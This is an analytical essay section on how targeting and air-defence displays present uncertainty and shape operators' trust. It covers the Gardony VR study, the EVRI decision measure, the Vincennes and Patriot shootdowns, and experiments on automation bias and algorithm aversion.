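Gardony and colleagues found a less encouraging result with a newer kind of display. They tested 36 active-duty American soldiers in virtual reality and analysed data from 29 of them. A simulated soldier walked towards each participant from 50 or 75 metres away, and the participant judged from the soldier's camouflage whether he was a friend or an enemy. Some targets wore a blend of the friendly and enemy patterns, which made them harder to identify. Participants also had to watch nearby windows for a civilian.

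In one condition, participants saw only a box around the target. In the others, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box showed an estimate from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy". The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate and steadier as the target approached. The researchers found little evidence that either display changed the overall error rate, although they had expected both to reduce errors and the dots to reduce them most. Distance and camouflage mattered far more. Participants were wrong about 40 percent of the time when the target started far away, compared with 30 percent when he started nearby.

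The results are more worrying for distant targets in unblended camouflage, where about 18 percent of the soldiers' "enemy" answers were wrong with the plain box and about 33 percent with the dots. The error rate for "friendly" answers was about the same, at 38 percent with the box and 37 percent with the dots. Gardony and colleagues interpret the loss of the soldiers' usual caution as a sign that they trust the display more when the target is hard to see. The estimates are imprecise and their ranges overlap, but an increase in friends labelled as enemies is the opposite of what a safety feature should produce.

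This result may not apply directly to a targeting cell, where an operator at a desk may have minutes to decide. The game rewarded speed, and participants answered in 3.3 seconds on average. A coding error also delayed the distant targets by about a second. The most important limitation is that the plain box gave no advice about whether a target was friend or enemy, so the experiment compared uncertain advice with no advice. It cannot show whether soldiers would have done better or worse with the same advice if the uncertainty had been hidden.

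*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) tested two ways of showing uncertainty on a map that staff share. It simulated a battle and showed the targets on a Tactical Awareness Kit, a military map application, with uncertain identities supplied by an aided target recognition system. One design put the probabilities in a label beside each target, and the other showed a dot that users had to hover over to read them. The label gave users better situation awareness, roughly an understanding of what is there and what it means. The sample was small, and better awareness does not guarantee better decisions. Still, developers who put the probabilities behind an extra action should probably expect some users to miss them.

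The most detailed recent comparison of numbers and colours as ways to show uncertainty used a customer service task. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) had 104 people answer emails about Wi-Fi adapters. An AI system ranked eight possible replies to each email, with either a decimal score or a traffic light. Participants knew that its top suggestion was right 80 percent of the time. For two of the ten emails, the system ranked the correct reply second.

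In one of those, the wrong reply scored 0.50 and the right one 0.24. The traffic lights showed yellow for the wrong reply and red for the right one, and 43 of the 51 people who saw them chose correctly, compared with 51 of the 53 who saw the decimals. The red light probably discouraged some people from choosing the right reply. In the other, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. There, 45 of the 51 people who saw the lights chose correctly, compared with 35 of the 53 who saw the decimals. The matching lights favored neither reply, while the decimals always showed one scoring higher.

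Markus and colleagues also found a difference they could not explain on an email where the system was right, and they did not randomise the order of the emails. Two cases from an office task provide little evidence about air strikes, but they illustrate the ranked-list problem well, since a precise number can make a weak preference look like a reason.

### When an item is worth displaying

A screen that showed every score, date and conflict would slow its users down. Horvitz and Barry (2013), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, offer a way to decide what to include. The paper, which dates from 1995 and went online in 2013, grew out of their work at NASA's Mission Control, where engineers watching the Space Shuttle's engines had to decide quickly whether to continue a burn, stop it or redirect fuel. By 1993 their software there listed possible faults in order of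 likelihood, with a graph of the probabilities beside them, so that users could see how much more likely one fault was than another.

Their measure is the expected value of revealed information, or EVRI. The computer works out which action would look best from the evidence already on the screen, and which would look best with one more item. It then judges both actions using the probabilities from all the evidence it holds:

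EVRI = expected utility of the best-looking action with the item − expected utility of the best-looking action without it

Utility here is a number for how good or bad an outcome is. For T-114, suppose the commander can strike or hold, with these utilities:

| | It is a launcher | It is a lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | +10 | −40 |
| Hold | −5 | 0 |

With these numbers, a strike is better than holding only if the probability of a launcher is above about 73 percent. Suppose the evidence on the screen puts it at 90 percent. On that evidence, the expected utility of a strike is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5, compared with −4.5 for holding. The system also has a report, not shown on the screen, that lorries load pipes at this shed, which would lower the probability to 50 percent. At 50 percent, a strike is worth −15 and holding −2.5. Showing the report would change the decision from strike to hold,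 so its EVRI is −2.5 − (−15) = 12.5.

If the report lowered the probability only to 85 percent, striking would still look best and the EVRI would be zero, because information that cannot change the action has no value on this measure. Horvitz and Barry then subtract the expected loss from the delay while people read the item. If a two-minute delay reduced the expected value by 1 unit, the report about the pipes would still be worth 11.5, but if the launcher were about to fire, the loss from the delay might exceed the value of the report.

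The method is useful for developers, but it can fail when the computer tests items one at a time. Suppose the odds that an object is a launcher are 9 to 1, and two separate warnings, an old date and a conflict with the radar, would each halve them. Either warning alone leaves the probability at 82 percent, so the best action is still to strike and the warning has an EVRI of zero. Together they lower it to 69 percent, and the best action is to hold. A program that checks the warnings one at a time would therefore hide both, although the formula can evaluate them as a set.

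EVRI also depends on value judgements. The −40 for striking a lorry is a judgement about the people in it, so the commander should set it, along with the criterion. EVRI doesn't help when the model fails to detect that conditions are unfamiliar, because its "all the evidence" probabilities are then wrong too. Horvitz and Barry let users open any information the system held, even if it wasn't displayed by default. That matters even more for a commander who has a legal duty to verify the target and may want to check a fact that the software treats as settled.

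### Whether showing uncertainty improves decisions

Showing uncertainty improves decisions only if the system estimates its own uncertainty well, the display conveys that estimate, the user gives it the right weight, and the user can act on it. Each of these conditions can fail separately.

A developer can measure calibration, which is how closely a system's confidence scores match how often it is right, but only with enough known answers. Suppose a force learns the truth about 20 detections that each had a score of 0.95. If the scores are well calibrated, it should expect one error. But a model that is right only 85 percent of the time would make one error or none in about 18 percent of such samples, so the force could easily miss the problem. Confirmed answers are usually scarce in a new place, where calibration is most doubtful. Gardony and colleagues mention two ways to use an estimate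 of the uncertainty that comes from the limits of a model's training: the system can withhold the label automatically, or show the uncertainty to the user. Both depend on detecting that the scene is unfamiliar.

There is fairly good evidence that displays can convey uncertainty. People could put Finger and Bisantz's degraded icons in order, and in *Displaying uncertainty* people largely agreed on which probabilities a symbol stood for. But these people's task was to read symbols. An operator with hundreds of tracks may not look closely at any of them, and a user of the shared tactical map could miss a probability by not hovering over the dot. It seems reasonable to conclude that a plain, visible label can convey a probability, and that developers should check this at realistic workloads.

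Giving uncertainty the right weight is harder. Participants in Wang and colleagues' study did this once they knew how reliable the device was, while the soldiers in Gardony and colleagues' study seem to have relied on the estimate most when they had the poorest view. That is sensible if the estimate is more accurate than their own eyesight at that distance, but their errors did not fall. Expectations also interfere. In another experiment that Bryant describes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village after reading a short briefing. When the briefing mentioned a general threat, they became readier to judge people hostile, misidentifying slightly more friends and neutral people without becoming significantly better at recognising real enemies. People may also show automation bias, relying on the machine more than its accuracy warrants, whatever number the screen shows beside its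 advice.

The kind of uncertainty also affects which errors people make. In a simulation, Bryant and Smith told participants to shoot only enemies, and varied which features were uncertain. When a friend might have a conspicuous feature normally found on enemies, participants shot more friends. When the enemies' features were uncertain, participants missed more enemies but did not shoot more friends. For T-114, "lorries here often carry long pipes" may therefore be a more useful warning than "launchers here vary in length", although both lower the same score.

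The last premise concerns what the user can do. A commander who sees 0.61 and can only "approve" or "refuse" can raise or lower the threshold for approval, but cannot learn anything more about the vehicle. If the commander also has a drone nearby and half an hour to spare, the same 0.61 is a reason to look at the vehicle from the side. Gardony and colleagues' participants could get better information by waiting for the target to come closer, but the game's points encouraged them to hurry. If a headquarters rewards the number of targets it processes, its staff may also hurry to a decision when the screen shows doubt, instead of gathering more information.

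The case for showing uncertainty is strongest where it points to a check someone can make. A date prompts the operator to look again, and a conflict between two sensors suggests where to look. A single percentage is less helpful because it doesn't show what is in doubt.

### A 95 percent score on a ten-year-old record

Suppose a record lists a building as a barracks with 95 percent confidence, based on a satellite image from 2016. If the model is perfectly calibrated, 95 of 100 buildings with that score were barracks when their images were taken. But a commander in 2026 needs to know whether the building is still a barracks, and the score doesn't measure that.

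If a model is 95 percent confident that a building in a ten-year-old picture is a barracks, the probability that it is still one depends on how often such buildings change use. If 1 percent of them stop being barracks each year, and none change back, the probability after ten years is 0.95 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 86 percent. At 3 percent a year it is 70 percent, and at 10 percent a year it is 33 percent. The screen would show 95 percent in every case. People had warned about old target data before the strike on the school in Minab, and improving the model's calibration on old pictures would not address that problem.

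A new picture may not settle the matter either. If the army left and a clinic moved in, the building could look much the same from above, and the model might again give 95 percent. The operator would need evidence of how people use the building now, such as who comes and goes.

The display should therefore show the record's date and the lack of later confirmation alongside the 95 percent. "Barracks in 2016, 95%; use not confirmed since" is accurate and lets the commander take the doubt into account. To combine the score and the age into one number, the developer would need to know how often barracks change use. An armed force could estimate that by picking 200 ten-year-old barracks records at random and checking the sites again. Suppose 190 of the records had been correct, and 60 of those buildings had since changed use. The chance that this record still described a barracks would then be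 about 65 percent, and the screen could show that figure with the date beside it.

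## Situation awareness in the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

An operator can know how reliable each item on a screen is and still be wrong about what is happening. Engineers use the term "situation awareness" for an accurate grasp of events. The usual definition, from the engineer Mica Endsley and her colleagues, has three levels: perceiving what is in the environment, comprehending what it means, and projecting what it will do in the near future. For T-114, the operator has to notice the long vehicle beside the shed, understand that it is a lorry carrying pipes, and foresee that workers will soon gather to unload it.

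People who watch the world through a computer also need to know what mode the system is in, what rules it uses to classify an object, and where a label came from. Mode confusion happens when a user is wrong about which state the system is in. For example, an operator who has forgotten that the map is replaying the last hour may see an empty road when there is now a bus on it.

Investigators often write that a crew "lost situation awareness". This explains little on its own, because it may just mean that the crew got things wrong. The term is more useful when investigators can say which fact the crew missed, where it was on the displays, and why nobody used it.

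### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The fullest record is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. The military was investigating its own officers, but Fogarty's team had the data tapes from Aegis, the ship's combined radar and command system. The tapes recorded the data in the computers and which buttons many operators pressed, but not what the captain did at his console.

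The captain, Will Rogers, and his senior officers faced four screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed a flat map with a symbol for each ship and aircraft, and could display its identity, course and speed, but not its altitude in real time. To find the altitude, an officer had to select the aircraft and read a number from a text panel on a console. Rogers did not normally use his panel because he thought his operators were better trained to read theirs, and that morning he was concentrating on the gunboats.

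The airliner climbed throughout its flight. But 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, the tactical information coordinator, a sailor who passed track data to the officers, began reporting that it was descending. Several others in the room also remembered a descent.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude that Aegis recorded | What a crew member later recalled |
|---|---|---|
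| 25 | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet, then falling |
| 15 | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 12 | 12,370 feet | Hearing that it had dropped 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10 | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

Some of these memories probably date from after the missiles hit. Fogarty's team traced one sailor's figure of 7,800 feet to a moment 33 seconds after impact, when the airliner was falling into the sea. Others who gave similar figures may have made the same mistake.

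That can't explain what the coordinator reported before the launch, and the investigators never fully accounted for it. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning a man certain he was watching an attack unconsciously changed the data to fit. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have mixed up altitude and range on his panel, or read out only the ranges, which others took for altitudes. The range was falling as the altitude rose, so a series of ranges would have sounded like a descent.

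Meanwhile, the crew were radioing warnings to the aircraft that correctly gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 over about three minutes. Anyone who compared these warnings would have known that it was climbing, but nobody in the room had the job of remembering the previous altitude. In Endsley's terms, individual sailors perceived the right numbers, but the officers who had to project what the aircraft would do next never put them together.

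### How an airliner became an F-14

An operator labelled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy" almost as soon as it took off, following standing instructions for aircraft coming from Iran. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, later ordered a correction to the guidance that gave this label to "all" such aircraft.

The crew then identified it as an F-14, a fighter that Iran also flew, because an identification operator briefly saw a military transponder code that American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. Transponders answer a coded radio query, a system known as identification friend or foe (IFF), and the airliner's replied throughout with a type of code that any aircraft can send. The operator had selected the airliner on his display as it left the airport, and the marker followed it out to sea. But he had to move the zone that his IFF equipment was reading by hand,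 and it stayed near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. The military code could have come from an aircraft on the ground there. This is close to a textbook case of mode confusion, since the operator thought he was querying the airliner when he was querying the airport.

Aegis never attached the military code to the airliner's track, but another operator tagged the track "F-14" on the large screen. Officers who looked up therefore saw the crew's guess among the radar data. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, and nobody else questioned the identification.

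The large screen also showed the civil airway as a single line, although the airway was 20 miles wide. The airliner was well inside it, about 3.4 miles from the centre. Rogers considered that distance suspicious, partly because the airliners he had seen before had kept close to the centre. A shaded band marking the airway's full width would have shown him that the aircraft was inside it.

The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft and judged it was not a threat. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, he assumed the Vincennes had a better picture and did not pass on his assessment.

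### The changed track number

Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474. The Sides was reporting the same aircraft as 4131, and when the computers matched the two tracks, they kept 4131 and dropped 4474. A British ship's data link then used 4474 for a friendly military jet more than 100 miles away.

According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, Rogers asked about 4474, the airliner's old track number, and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet that had the number by then. The 1988 investigation concluded that no "track crossover" had occurred. The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Fogarty's team ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, which is a different problem from someone asking about the old number.

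The tapes provide some evidence of the confusion. They show that an operator selected 4474 for five seconds, while the jet was flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 or 450 knots, but Aegis tracked it at about 380. However, the coordinator knew that the number had changed, and 4474 had disappeared from the system before he began his final reports that the airliner was descending. The changed number may well explain the wrong speed and some early talk of a descent, but it probably doesn't explain the reports just before Rogers fired.

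A developer could prevent this confusion fairly easily by making the system keep a retired number out of use for an hour, or display "now 4131" when someone requests 4474.

### Buttons that did not work

The tapes also show mode confusion at the weapons controls. The anti-air warfare coordinator, who should have been checking the air picture, pressed "engage" four times, and each time the system responded "select weapon". He pressed the correct button, "standard missile", only after Rogers had turned the firing key. Meanwhile, another operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a radar to guide the missile. The requests failed because the coordinator had not completed the authorisation.

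This confusion delayed the launch slightly, so it did not directly cause the shootdown. But an officer trying to work out what input a machine needs has less attention left for an aircraft's altitude. A message such as "choose a missile type first" might have saved the coordinator several seconds. The coordinator was also inexperienced in the post. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to a seat next to his own, and Crist concluded that this removed a second check on the reports.

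### Whether to blame the display or the crew

Before the Pentagon released the report, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described leaked findings that blamed sailors for misreading the radar data. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) goes further, stating that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The paper gives this as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do.

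The official record doesn't support the claim that Aegis identified an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the investigation that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that people still had to judge this. Aegis had the correct altitude, speed and transponder code. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone, so Kahn and colleagues are right that accurate machine data went unused.

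Rogers's chief adviser on air threats had a panel in front of him showing that the aircraft was climbing, but he did not look at it. He told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He trusted colleagues he had worked with before, and there is no sign that he considered the displayed altitude and decided it was wrong, so "rejected" is also too strong a word.

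Other officials thought the display needed changing. Crowe recommended that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen, along with the vital data, so that officers didn't have to switch between displays. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the devices that display critical information about approaching targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported that the investigators' recommendations included better Aegis displays and better training.

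The display probably contributed to the error. Officers could see the aircraft's altitude, a crucial fact, only if they decided to check it, and an officer who is sure of something has little reason to check. An arrow on the large screen would have shown everyone that the coordinator was wrong. It is less clear whether Rogers would then have held his fire. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal", while Crowe doubted that altitude alone would have changed the decision. The aircraft was still approaching, it had not answered any warnings, and it could have attacked from 13,000 feet. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

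### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, examines what led to these shootdowns. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) The Tornado appeared as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 appeared as a ballistic missile. Two of the 11 engagements in which American Patriot units fired (18 percent) were against these friendly aircraft.

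The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot crews had very little outside information. The IFF system meant to recognise friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The links between Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships did not reliably combine what each had detected. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", and sometimes had only a weak connection to its own battalion headquarters.

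Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board thought this would suit a heavy missile attack, in which people might react too slowly. But in about 30 days of war there were nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. With around 60 Patriot units deployed, the board estimated that units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If the software had misclassified an aircraft as a missile only once in two million observations, four million observations would still have produced two such errors. Scarce targets have the same effect in the example of the town with one launcher.

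The crews saw little of the evidence behind a classification. MIT Technology Review describes a control station that displays the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. Such an icon, like T-114's solid red one, does not show whether the object barely met the rule. According to Hawley, the crew that fired at the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide. Few people could open a second display, understand it and change their minds in that time, so anything that might have corrected the crew's understanding, such as a route reserved for returning aircraft, had to be on the main screen already.

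The Patriot crews also misunderstood the system itself. Operational tests had shown that its software sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles. Hawley found that developers had not fully fixed this problem and that operator training did not cover it, so crews still believed the system could not confuse an aircraft with a missile. Their training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in tracking all the aircraft around them had weakened.

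Hawley therefore blames the operators less than the people who designed the system, wrote its procedures and trained its crews. He worked for the Army Research Laboratory, and his account relies partly on classified inquiries, so outsiders cannot check all of it. But the Defense Science Board independently reached a similar conclusion about automation and displays, and recommended giving operators more control. Hawley adds that more control would help only if the operators also had more expertise. (How much of the work a machine should do by itself is a separate question, discussed under control and room to manoeuvre.)

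In both cases, the people deciding whether to fire saw a wrong label more easily than the facts that would have cast doubt on it. Aegis had correctly measured the Airbus climbing, but a person had labeled it "F-14", so more trust in the computer's data could have saved it. Patriot's software had labeled the Tornado a "missile", so less trust in the computer's classification could have saved that aircraft. A screen that kept measurements separate from labels, with "climbing, 12,000 feet" from the radar and "F-14" from a named operator, would not require anyone to decide in general whether to trust the machine.

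### Whether redesigned systems did better

The Army changed Patriot's software after the war and tested the new version with a larger command post, the Fire Coordination Center, which was supposed to give commanders a fuller picture. Hawley's team helped evaluate the test. Mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", as were lost tracks, tracks the software had wrongly joined, and network failures.

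In this test, a better screen and a larger staff were not enough to prevent the old errors among poorly prepared crews. The soldiers had attended the training sessions but had not reached the required standard, so nobody could tell whether the errors came from the redesigned system or from the people using it. Hawley calls such an exercise a "hollow test".

The US Navy responded to the Vincennes shootdown with a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which built and tested a new display for officers in a ship's command centre. In a more recent doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, *Human-Machine Interfaces for Future Submarine Control Rooms*, Fay (2023) redesigned two displays that submarine operators use to work out where other vessels are, and compared the new versions with the old.

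A submarine that only listens can tell a sound's direction but not its distance. Suppose two ships start in the same direction from a stationary submarine and travel on parallel courses. A ship four miles away moving at 5 knots will produce the same series of bearings as a ship eight miles away moving at 10 knots. In target motion analysis, an operator uses the changing bearings and other clues to estimate each vessel's distance, course and speed, and this estimate is called a solution. Sonar and target motion analysis normally have separate screens.

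Fay combined them using ecological interface design, in which designers study the physical relations and limits that govern the work, then draw them on the screen so that users can see them directly. An ecological display for the Vincennes might have plotted the aircraft's altitude against its distance, next to the path an attacking fighter would need to follow. The airliner's climb would have appeared as a rising line, so the crew would not have had to remember earlier readings.

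The same participants used the different submarine interfaces, so a design was less likely to look better just because abler people had used it. Fay measured how many sound contacts participants assigned to trackers, whether they correctly merged contacts that came from the same vessel, and how far their best solutions were from the vessels' true positions. Participants also rated each interface for usability and workload. The combined design produced statistically significant improvements in performance, usability and workload over current interfaces. These improvements are unlikely to be due to chance, but they could still be small.

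Fay also tested a second new interface, a "mashup" based on user-centred design, which starts from what users need and prefer. Participants found the mashup easier to use and less work. They assigned trackers better with it, but placed the other vessels better with the ecological interface. Fay suggests that each design did well at what its method emphasised and that a blend might be better still.

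Counting operators' errors with each targeting screen is a better way to choose between designs than asking which one they like. In a submarine, the more popular new design was worse at showing where the other vessels were. Hawley similarly criticizes Patriot's evaluators for relying heavily on questionnaires, even though operators who are new to a system often "don't know what they don't know".

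### What changes with machine learning

Aegis and Patriot used rules that engineers could write down. One rule active on the Vincennes labelled certain unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if they were flying at 55,000 feet or higher and between 1,150 and 2,200 knots. An operator could learn this rule and know that an airliner would never trigger it. The classifier that put a yellow box around T-114 has no such rule for the operator to learn, and even its developer may be unable to predict which lorries it will label as launchers.

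Awareness of the system then has to come from testing. From images with known answers, an operator can learn that the model often mistakes pipe lorries for launchers, or that it makes more errors in snow. That knowledge goes out of date when the developer retrains or replaces the model, as with Claude in Maven. The interface should show when the model last changed, and the operator needs new examples of its errors before relying on it again.

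AI targeting systems have almost the same problem with track numbers. Software that merges detections from many feeds will sometimes join two vehicles into one record or split one vehicle into two records. If the software merges T-114 into T-131 while a lawyer is reviewing T-114, anyone who asks for T-114 should get the merged record and a note of what changed.

Ecological design carries over less easily. It works well for altitude, distance and speed because these follow known physical laws. A developer could use it to show how long a missile will take to arrive and how far a bus could travel in that time. But no physical law distinguishes a barracks from a clinic. The nearest equivalent is probably a record of how people use the building over a week, which an operator could compare with records from known barracks and clinics.

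## Reliance on the machine's advice

An operator can accept the machine's label without reading any of the other information on the screen, even when every relevant fact is there. Automation bias, or relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice, for example by nominating a pipe lorry as a target because the screen labels it a launcher. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because no alert came. For example, a reviewer who sees no blue no-strike box on Maven's map may assume there is no clinic nearby, when there is one that nobody has put on the no-strike list.

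Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice more often than its accuracy warrants. An operator who has seen the model label a fairground ride as a launcher might dismiss its next ten detections, even if some of them are real launchers.

Appropriate reliance means following the advice as often as its accuracy justifies. Suppose an operator identifies 70 percent of vehicles correctly and the model 85 percent, their errors are independent, and launchers and lorries are equally common. When the model labels a vehicle a launcher and the operator thinks it is a lorry, the model will be right about 71 percent of the time. An operator who must choose between the two answers should choose the model's, and will be wrong in about 29 percent of these cases even without any bias. If snow cut the model's accuracy to 50 percent, it would be right in only 30 percent of these disagreements, and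 operators should keep their own answer. In general, the machine's answer is more likely to be correct only if the machine is right more often than the person on that sort of case.

The judgment more likely to be right may still be too uncertain to justify a strike. With the utilities given earlier for T-114, the commander needs a probability of about 73 percent to strike, so a disagreement like this one is mainly a reason to look again.

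### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A more accurate system makes fewer mistakes, but its users may catch a smaller share of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with automation that was consistently highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

One likely reason is that checking finds fewer errors as the machine becomes more accurate. Suppose an operator reviews 200 records a day and each check takes two minutes. If one record in five is wrong, a careful operator can find 40 errors in just under seven hours. If one in 200 is wrong, the same work finds only one. The checking may still be well worth the time, since that error could kill a family, but the operator notices the time spent every day and may never hear about the deaths. Operators who seldom see an error also get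 little practice at recognising one.

The number of wrong proposals that get through is the number the system makes multiplied by the share that reviewers miss. If a system is wrong in 10 of 100 proposals and reviewers miss 20 percent of the errors, 2 get through. If a better system is wrong in 4 of 100, but its reviewers are less careful and miss 70 percent, 2.8 get through. A system that was wrong in only 1 of 100 would let fewer errors through than either, even if nobody checked it. A moderate improvement can therefore let more errors through if it is large enough to make reviewers trust the system but too small to make their checks unnecessary.

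### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested future officers for automation bias and algorithm aversion. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took a survey in which they identified aircraft. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all 25 or younger and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten scored rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft. In some scored rounds their first answer was final. In the others they then received advice labelled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The adviser was described either as extensively tested and trained or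 as still in testing.

The researchers chose at random whether the advice would be right. They counted errors only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer after any advice | 23% | 14% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
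| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The adjusted figures control for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets, so the difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

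The table's two sets of figures for wrong advice seem to describe the same mistakes. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds and got AI advice in about 44 percent of them, or roughly 520, which is close to the 516 rounds in which Kahn and colleagues count 20 errors (3.9 percent). The advice was probably correct in about half of those rounds, so 8.3 percent is the better estimate of how often cadets who received wrong advice followed it.

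The same arithmetic casts doubt on the figures for algorithm aversion. If the advice was correct in about 258 of the 516 rounds, 229 rejections would mean that cadets rejected correct advice 89 percent of the time. Kahn and colleagues say they selected rounds in which the advice contradicted the cadet's first answer, but the totals suggest they also counted rounds in which the cadet was already right, received the same answer from the AI and kept it. If cadets were as accurate as they had been in practice, such rounds would account for about 200 of the 229. The finding that aversion was far more common than bias in both groups may therefore come mostly from the way they counted.

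Kahn and colleagues also give a second set of switching rates, 11.6 percent for the public and 6.5 percent for the cadets, without explaining why these are about half the rates in their summary tables. By this measure, cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when it described the adviser as still in testing. They switched at nearly the same rate whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Neither distinction significantly affected the public's answers.

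Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to the description as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Responding this way would be a good habit in a headquarters where systems described as "extensively tested" are more accurate. In the experiment, the description presumably didn't indicate accuracy, because the researchers had randomised the accuracy of the advice.

It is unclear why the cadets were less likely to follow wrong advice. They were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the academy selects its students, so they may have differed from the public before they enrolled. They also did much better in the practice rounds. The public did little better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to follow advice. The adjusted comparison includes practice scores, but five rounds measure ability only roughly. Background in AI did not significantly predict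 the errors, which weakens the case that AI education explains the gap.

Kahn and colleagues say they cannot establish the cause. They also note that the experiment measured only errors of commission, and that a person may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the machine. Sergeants, older officers and members of other services might behave differently. A military that orders its staff to trust an algorithm too much could get bad results even from people who have no such bias.

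### Random advice and recommended missiles

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults from the general public. Participants with the least background in AI switched their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to AI among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and better judgement among people who know a lot.

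Some of the advice was right, though, so switching to it was not always a sign of bias. Better evidence comes from participants who had done badly in practice. Their switches were correct about half the time if they had little background in AI and nearly 70 percent of the time if they had a lot. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI fully correctly, so the results for people who know the most about AI are uncertain.

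Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had a robot advise participants in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. The robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, so its advice was deliberately worthless. The participant answered again, and then chose whether to fire a missile.

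When the robot disagreed, 135 students in a laboratory reversed their answers 58.3 percent of the time, and 423 people online did so 67.3 percent of the time. The students' first answers were right in 72.1 percent of rounds, but when the robot had disagreed, their final answers were right 53.8 percent of the time. The corresponding figures online were 65.0 percent and 41.3 percent, the latter worse than chance. People were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian".

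The robot had said at the start that it could make mistakes, but participants never learned which answers were correct, so they could not discover that its advice was random. The online group rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If those ratings had been right, changing their answers on its advice would have been sensible. They overestimated the robot's reliability, and a display of its measured reliability might have corrected this.

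These reversal rates are far higher than the cadets' 8.3 percent, but the two measures differ. Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements with the AI, while the cadets' figure seems to include rounds in which the AI repeated a mistake they had already made. The cadets could also check the advice against a picture, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of an image that was no longer shown.

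People don't always check a machine's advice, even when they can. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which participants watched gauges while doing a tracking task. Of 40 people, 39 followed incorrect automated directives, although other indications contradicted the directives and participants could have checked them.

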